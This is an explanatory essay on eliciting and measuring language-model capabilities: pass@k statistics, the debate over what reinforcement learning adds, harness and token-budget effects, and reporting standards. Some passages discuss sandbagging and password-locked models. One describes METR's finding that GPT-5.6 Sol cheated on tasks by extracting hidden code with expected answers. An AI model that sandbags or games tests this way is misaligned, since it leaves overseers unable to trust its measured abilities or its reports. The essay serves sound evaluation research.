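*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if a model's average performance over a range of prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. A model that solves a task with one prompt in a hundred lacks the ability by this definition, but has it if ability is defined by the best case. The average matters more to someone who types whatever comes to mind, while the best case matters more to someone worried about what a determined user could get out of the model.

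A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. As *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, a single wrong answer may come from an unlucky sample, an ambiguous question or software that misread the response. On a task with several parts, an early mistake can hide the model's ability to do a later part. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) deals with this by giving the model the correct results of the earlier parts and scoring only the part of interest. A tester could have done the same with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the coronavirus mutation, supplying the right position to test the model's knowledge separately from its counting.

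### Where elicitation turns into teaching

The set of allowed methods needs limits, because a prompt that contains the answers would give any model a perfect score. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. For translating single words from French, a reasonable prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

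Many prompts fall between the dictionary and the translator. The worked examples that PaLM-2 copied on the truth-telling puzzles were closer to the dictionary, and the nonsensical chocolate examples were closer to the translator.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly it falls outside the definition above, but it can still be evidence about the original model, depending on how much information it adds. If a model starts to write good programs after training on one solved problem, it must already have had nearly everything it needed to do so. If it needs 10,000 solutions, it may have learned the skill from them. These cases differ only in degree, so it is useful to report the number of training examples.

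### What many attempts can show

Sampling a model repeatedly can uncover an ability that a single response misses. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct. If each response is independently correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5 percent, a single attempt usually fails, but pass@64 is about 96 percent. To estimate pass@k, testers usually draw a larger number of responses, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then use

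pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain no correct one. With 10 responses, of which 2 are correct, 56 of the 120 groups of three contain no correct response, so pass@3 is about 53 percent.

Repeated sampling is especially useful for base models, which often put the answer in the wrong format or ramble. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model's scores shifted a lot with the quality and length of the worked examples. For hard problems, its developers dropped the examples because they can restrict how long the model reasons, and relied on pass@k over many samples.

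A high pass@k doesn't always indicate ability, though. Random guessing among four options has a pass@16 of 99 percent. Even on the AIME, a school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing would give a pass@1024 of 64 percent. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved when the user has no way to recognise the correct response. A programmer with a good set of tests can pick out the one working program in 64, but a student with 64 answers to a mathematics problem can't pick out the correct one. A majority vote would probably discard it if it appeared only 5 percent of the time.

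A test average can also mislead, because a model with a lower average may be able to solve more of the problems. Suppose one model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems, while another has a 60 percent chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the second model averages 48 percent and the first 5 percent. With 64 attempts per problem, the first solves about 96 problems and the second solves 80.

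### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reliability?

That reversal is central to a dispute about reasoning models. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics. The training may have given the model a new ability or made it reliably produce solutions it previously wrote only occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 responses per problem. The trained versions did better when few responses were drawn, but the base versions generally caught up and then overtook them as the number increased.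 On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 responses per problem.

They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-style problems. The table shows the model's scores on 821 problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
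| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning comes from the base model and stays within its limits. By contrast, training a model on long solutions written by a stronger one raised pass@k throughout. Yue and colleagues describe this training, which is teaching in the sense above, as adding new reasoning patterns.

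The data support a narrower claim better than the broad one. When the researchers compared six training algorithms, three of the trained models matched or slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems. The table also shows that most of the improvement in pass@1 comes in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss comes later. Because correct answers could be lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the responses to the hardest AIME problems the base model had solved, after removing problems that were easy to guess. They found a valid chain of thought for five of the six problems, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

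Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, also support the reliability view. They changed how they sampled from the base model without changing its weights. Suppose a model has four possible responses to a problem. One starts with "First" and has a probability of 40 percent, and three start with "12" and have 20 percent each. Choosing one token at a time favours "12" by 60 to 40, and a lower temperature strengthens that preference. Squaring the probabilities of the whole responses gives 0.16 for the one starting with "First" and 0.12 for the other three combined (0.04 each), so "First" becomes the more likely start.

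A real model has too many possible responses to list, so the sampler repeatedly rewrites a response from a random point onwards. It decides whether to keep each new version by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the old and new versions. With small models, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500 and beat it on a programming test, using one final answer per problem and no check on correctness. The sampler uses extra computation for every question, but these results show that a base model's ordinary single-response score can be far below L(E) when E includes better sampling.

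### The replies

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. They counted a response as correct only if its chain of thought was also correct. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a trained 32-billion-parameter model then stayed ahead of its base model up to k = 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, and on two easier tests the base model soon solved the problems with correct reasoning too as k increased.

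The guessing calculation suggests that this objection is serious for the AIME, but its weak point is the grading. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning in each response several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. If the grader gave the trained model better marks for its tidier style, the measured gap would be larger than the real one.

Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling average can hide new abilities. During training, a model typically tries each problem eight times. A success rate of one in eight already makes pass@256 nearly 100 percent, so more practice on that problem can't raise this measure, but it can make the model's responses more alike, which lowers its chances on other problems. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times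 became solvable during training, while a larger number stopped being solvable.

Some of that movement must be noise, because a problem with a 0.2 percent chance of being solved per attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60 percent of the time. Their training experiments are better evidence. One method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems that the model has just failed on all eight attempts. The table compares it with REINFORCE, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

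| Test | Pass@1: base → new method (%) | Pass@256: base (%) | Pass@256: ordinary training (%) | Pass@256: new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.5 → 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 → 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 → 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The loss at large k is evidently avoidable, at least up to 256 attempts. Unless the loss appears only at larger k, this is hard to reconcile with *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), whose subtitle claims that every gain at pass@1 comes with a loss at pass@k. But the table is weaker evidence that the model gained new abilities, because three of the four pass@256 scores barely differ from the base model's and the gain on the AIME is three problems out of 30.

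When Yuan and colleagues also accepted a boxed answer anywhere in a response, the base model's scores rose on every test. They conclude that part of the gain from short training runs comes from learning to present answers in the format the scoring requires. Strict scoring alone, with the same prompt and sampling, can therefore make a base model's score understate its mathematical ability.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of a new ability in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a computer game about building factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes, and invented the programming language for the puzzles, so no model can have seen solutions in it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because the model never solved a puzzle and so got no reward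 to learn from.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved under 1 percent of the puzzles. Then its success rate jumped to nearly 100 percent. Before this training, the model had failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 4,000. If this change counts as making a rare success reliable, so does almost any learning. The partial credit gave the model extra guidance but no solutions.

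Results on combining skills are mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems joined in pairs and tested them on problems joined in threes. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4 percent accuracy with this training, compared with 40.3 percent when trained on single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target number. After training, models also handled larger puzzles and solutions with a structure they had not practised.

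In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain steps only if the model had already seen some chained examples. *OMEGA* (2025), which tests mathematical generalisation, reports that models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem needed a new strategy.

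Gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable are also less distinct than the dispute suggests. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It will complete the solution about four times in 100,000, so even 256 attempts would almost always produce no correct solution. If training raises each step to 95 percent, the model succeeds 36 percent of the time. It can now solve a problem that was out of its reach, even though it could already do every step some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument more generally.

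Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics seems mostly to have made these models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally, though the robot puzzles show that it can do more than that. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so we can conclude little from it about how much the largest reasoning models gained from their much longer training.

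### Testing the methods on a hidden ability

Nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do, so a tester can't tell how close a method has come to bringing out its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. They then tried to recover that performance without the password.

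The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and most of them imitated one with a billion. The table summarises the results.

| Method | How much of the hidden performance it recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few good solutions | Most of it in programming and mathematics, often after a single solution |
| Fine-tuning on good critiques of faulty programs | A large part, but never all |
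| Fine-tuning on correct multiple-choice answers | Most of it, after a few hundred answers |
| Fine-tuning on solutions by a weaker model | Some, but often far from all |
| Reinforcement learning on programs and critiques | Most of it |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Much less when the imitated model was very weak |

Reinforcement learning struggled with mathematics for the same reason it first failed on the robot puzzles. The locked model imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it rarely produced a correct solution that training could reward. The locked model certainly had the ability, so a failed training run can't prove that an ability is absent.

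Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had a different password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest. A single demonstration can't teach a model much about programming, so these recoveries are good examples of eliciting an ability without teaching it.

Password locks may be easier to undo than the obstacles in ordinary models. When Greenblatt and colleagues built small models with the lock in place from the start of training, they needed two to four times as much data to unlock them. They also made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that both prompting and further training have easily unlocked such models, and that success on an easy lock is better evidence of a weak lock than of a strong method. Models might also sandbag,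 or deliberately underperform, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning.

### What would justify "cannot"?

Repeated failure under one prompt shows only that a model is unlikely to succeed with that prompt. If a model fails 64 times out of 64, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 4.6 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 1,000 failures, that limit is 0.3 percent. Researchers often treat failure across a very large number of samples as a sign that a model can't solve a problem, as *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) does. That conclusion is reasonable for the prompt and sampling method tested, but the model might succeed with a worked example or a larger token budget.

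The evidence that a model lacks an ability is much stronger if methods that work in different ways all fail to reveal it. For a reasoning task, a tester could allow a long chain of thought, try several prompts with and without examples, sample many times, supply the results of earlier steps and fine-tune on a few good solutions. The tester can check these methods by running them on a comparable model with a known hidden ability. If they can't recover that ability, their failure on the model under test is only weak evidence.

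Failure after fine-tuning on many correct solutions is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure under any prompt, provided the model had enough training to learn from them. But failure after training can still mislead. A tester who had trained the Qwen model on the robot puzzles with pass-or-fail rewards alone, or had stopped 400 steps into the second stage, would have reported that it couldn't learn them. Before training on the puzzles, the model did seem unable to solve them, but that was no evidence about what it could do after better training.

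A theoretical proof can show that no prompt or setting of the weights would let a model solve a problem, which no experiment can show. But the known limits mostly apply to transformers answering long problems without written steps, so they can't explain a failure like GPT-4o's with three cups.

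## How should an evaluation prompt a model and report the result?

How an evaluation should prompt a model depends on what the score is for. A test of what users will get should use default settings, and a test for a dangerous ability should use the strongest elicitation the tester can manage. A comparison of models should apply the same rules to all of them or put equal effort into tuning each one. The report also has to describe the set-up, because one current model scored 63 percent on a benchmark with one harness and nearly 100 percent with another.

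### Choosing the settings

Suppose a company wants to know how often a chatbot will answer its customers' billing questions correctly. The tester should send typical questions through the product as customers will use it, with its system prompt and default thinking setting, and without adding "think step by step". Adding a CoT prompt that customers won't type could make the score too high, while requiring single-letter answers to make marking easier could make it too low, because the model may skip working it would normally write. The result goes out of date when a developer changes a default, and it is little guide to what a determined user could get out of the model.

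A test of whether a model could help someone break into a computer network could miss the danger if it uses default settings, because an attacker can try hundreds of prompts, pay for long runs and build special tools. The tester should allow long reasoning, supply tools, sample repeatedly and perhaps fine-tune the model. The resulting score will overstate what ordinary users get, and after heavy fine-tuning it may partly reflect what the tester taught the model. It can still understate the danger, since an attacker may find a method the tester didn't try.

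Comparing models under identical conditions can favour one of them. R1-Zero's template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 38.2 percent to zero, so a comparison that used this template for every model would have put Qwen last for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability. Tuning the prompt for each model avoids this, but the effort should be equal, and equal effort is hard to define. A developer may spend weeks on the prompt for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's. One workable rule is to try the same number of prompts on every model, pick each model's best prompt on practice problems, and score it on new ones.

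### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal, and the score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, reports Astra's results with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The table gives the scores on unpublished games and the cost of each test.

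| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness (%) | Score, Provider Adapter harness (%) | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

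The harnesses differ in what the model can read when it chooses its next move. With the Standard harness, Astra can use information from earlier steps only if it wrote that information in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests. When the history gets too long, this harness uses compaction, which condenses earlier material so that the model can continue.

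OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's hidden reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again before every move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. A harness that deletes the steps a model has written removes much of their benefit. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

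Extra spending can't explain Astra's improvement, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. Preserved reasoning may not explain all of it either. With reasoning effort at "none", Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. A better record of earlier moves may explain most of that gain.

It is also odd that "none" beat "low" by almost 18 points with the Standard harness. With thinking off, Astra may have reasoned in its visible notes, which that harness keeps. This is a guess, and the difference could partly be chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run.

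ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models through the same minimal interface. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, because they better match real use. Both positions are reasonable, but they serve different purposes, so scores from the two setups shouldn't be compared directly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

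A more elaborate harness doesn't always raise the score. METR (2026), which tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, compared two coding products with its own general-purpose harnesses. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, giving each model the same token budget in both harnesses. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Because Claude Code's score had not clearly levelled off, METR reran it with four times the budget, and the result barely changed.

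### How much should a model be allowed to write?

A token limit can hide an ability, just as a bad prompt can. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best current models on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

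Tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The limit can also distort trends. For models from the past year, AISI estimated a rate of progress about 60 percent higher with the larger token budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with token budgets far above the usual ones. The table shows the average gain from the extra tokens. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the comparison starts from the top of that range.

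| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

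The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each problem changes the score by more than eight percentage points. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because their usual token budgets were already large. But the usual budget for HealthBench is small, and using 600 times as many tokens still produced almost no gain.

The rules for submitting answers also affected these scores. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A programmer can often get such feedback by running tests, but someone who asks a hard history question usually can't. When McFadyen and colleagues scored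 only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

Testers can therefore learn more by reporting accuracy at several budgets than at one. If accuracy is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can achieve. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found that performance in simulated attacks on two networks rose by about the same amount each time the budget grew by a given factor, with no plateau.

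### What evaluators and developers disclose

In its guidelines for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, METR (2024) recommends, at a minimum, letting the model write a chain of thought, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context. It also recommends that testers use the best-performing version of the model and harness, improve their methods on practice tasks and then score the model on separate test tasks.

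Testers should also look at why the model failed. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is easy to fix and unrelated to ability, such as a refusal, a formatting mistake or a bug that cuts off the question. Testers can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult concept, they should try to improve its performance on the practice tasks but still count any remaining failures on the test as failures.

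Some fixes help on one task but hurt on another. For instance, a model that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of tokens. METR lets testers repair such failures during the test or look for a general solution on the practice tasks.

When METR compared harnesses, some of the failures were spurious. Its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR scored those runs again.

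Under METR's guidelines, testers should read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain what went wrong. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. They can check the whole procedure by running it on a familiar model or a password-locked one. METR describes its advice as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines.

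Developers' system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, contain some of this information. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts refusals as successes on tests of dangerous knowledge, which gives an upper bound on the model's performance. This is cautious, but it can make a model look more capable when it is only more reluctant to answer. Suppose one model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets half of the other 80 right. It scores 40 percent, with an upper bound of 60 percent. A second model with the same knowledge refuses 40 questions and gets half of the other 60 right, so it scores 30 percent, with an upper bound of 70 percent. A report therefore needs to give the number of refusals as well.

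OpenAI (2026) also keeps a change log in the Astra card, where it noted in late September that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Without such a note, readers might compare one model's score on the old test with another's on the new one. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI disclosed that it had not rerun its safety tests on the "pro" version, which uses additional parallel computation, because it considered the results for the ordinary thinking version a good substitute. This disclosure lets readers decide how far to rely on that assumption.

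Outside evaluators depend on developers for some of this information. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited chain of thought and to a "railfree" version of the model (presumably one with fewer safeguards), along with a guide to setting up the Codex harness.

Even with good access, the result can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. In its June evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable.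 It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the prompt could change the score without changing how well the model solves tasks honestly.

### Giving the old method a fair chance

A new prompting method can look good because the researchers compared it with a weak CoT prompt. Suppose a new method scores 82 percent on GSM8K with Mathstral. Pushkin and colleagues got at most 74.2 percent with the dataset's worked examples, but 83.8 percent with the problem alone. If the researchers reported only the comparison with worked examples, the method would look almost eight points better, even though it is nearly two points worse than using the problem alone. Readers would also underestimate Mathstral, because they wouldn't know that it scores above 80 percent without any special method.

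Researchers should tune the chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt as carefully as the new method. They should try it with and without examples, use the same answer format and token limit for both methods, and include the problem alone as a third condition. If they choose the new method's best wording from 20 versions, they should also try 20 versions of the CoT prompt.

The methods should also use the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, PaLM-2 Large solved 75.1 percent of problems with one response to a CoT prompt and 85.3 percent with a vote over ten responses. A new method that generated ten responses and reached 82 percent would appear to improve on CoT by seven points if the baseline used a single response, but it would be three points worse than the vote over ten.

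Matching the total number of tokens isn't always enough, because a model can use them in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate was 41.7 percent for one long run and 60.6 percent for ten short ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, the rates were much closer, at 67.3 and 70.1 percent. The ten-run scores are pass@10, so they can be matched in practice only if someone can recognise the right answer. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs on FrontierMath.

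Counting only output tokens can understate computation, because an agent that rereads a long history before every action may write little but process a great deal of text. McFadyen and colleagues instead count the text the model reads, its reasoning and its answers. A graph of accuracy against total tokens for both methods is usually more informative than a comparison at one budget, since it shows whether the new method is better at every budget or only at large ones.

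### Is a three-point gain real?

Even a fair comparison can produce a difference by chance. Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 questions (70 percent) when it gets the question alone, and 146 (73 percent) when the tester adds a CoT prompt. With the prompt, 11 results changed from wrong to right, 5 changed from right to wrong, and the other 184 stayed the same.

Because both conditions use the same questions, the tester can use a paired test, which looks at the changes on each question. With *b* answers fixed, *c* broken and *n* questions, the standard error of the gain is

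SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the standard error is √(16 − 36/200) / 200, or about 2 percentage points. The usual 95 percent range extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured gain, from roughly −1 to +7 points. Because the range includes both zero and useful gains, the test hasn't established that the prompt has any effect or ruled out a useful one.

A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the prompt had no effect and each of the 16 changes was equally likely to be a fix or a break, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would happen about 21 percent of the time. With 5 answers broken, the prompt would have needed to fix at least 15 to bring that chance below the usual threshold of 5 percent.

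If the tester had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would have been about 4.5 points. Pairing the scores by question reduces the error because the same hard questions lower both scores. Using more questions reduces it further. If the prompt fixed and broke answers at the same rates on 800 questions, it would fix 44 and break 20. The gain would still be 3 points, but the standard error would be about 1 point, so the effect would be fairly clear.

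When a model samples its responses, some answers will change even if the prompt doesn't. The tester can check this by running the questions twice without the CoT prompt. If about 16 results also change between those runs, sampling alone could account for the changes seen with the CoT prompt. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but a test with 25 answers to each of 200 questions still covers only 200 questions.

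### What the report should contain

A report should give readers enough detail to repeat the test and see what might have raised or lowered the score. Under its policy, which covers much of this, ARC Prize labels the harness, declares any tools and explains why it left out a reasoning level. The policy also sets a limit of $10,000 per run, yet every Astra result in the table cost more than $17,000. A report should therefore give the amount spent as well as any planned limit.

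For the 200-question test, a short but adequate record might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Item | What the tester reports |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone, or the question followed by "Think step by step."; both versions ask for the answer on the last line; no system prompt or worked examples |
| Thinking setting | Off in both conditions; 171 of the 200 default responses contained written steps before the answer |
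| Budget | At most 4,000 tokens per response; two responses reached the limit; average length 310 tokens by default and 420 with the CoT prompt |
| Harness | One request per question, with no tools or memory |
| Samples | One response per question and condition, at a temperature of 0.7 |
| Failed formats | Four default responses had the right answer in the wrong place and counted as wrong; none with the CoT prompt; no refusals |

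The four default responses in the last row were among the 11 that the CoT prompt appeared to fix. If the tester counts them as correct, the prompt fixed seven answers and broke five, and the gain falls from three points to one.
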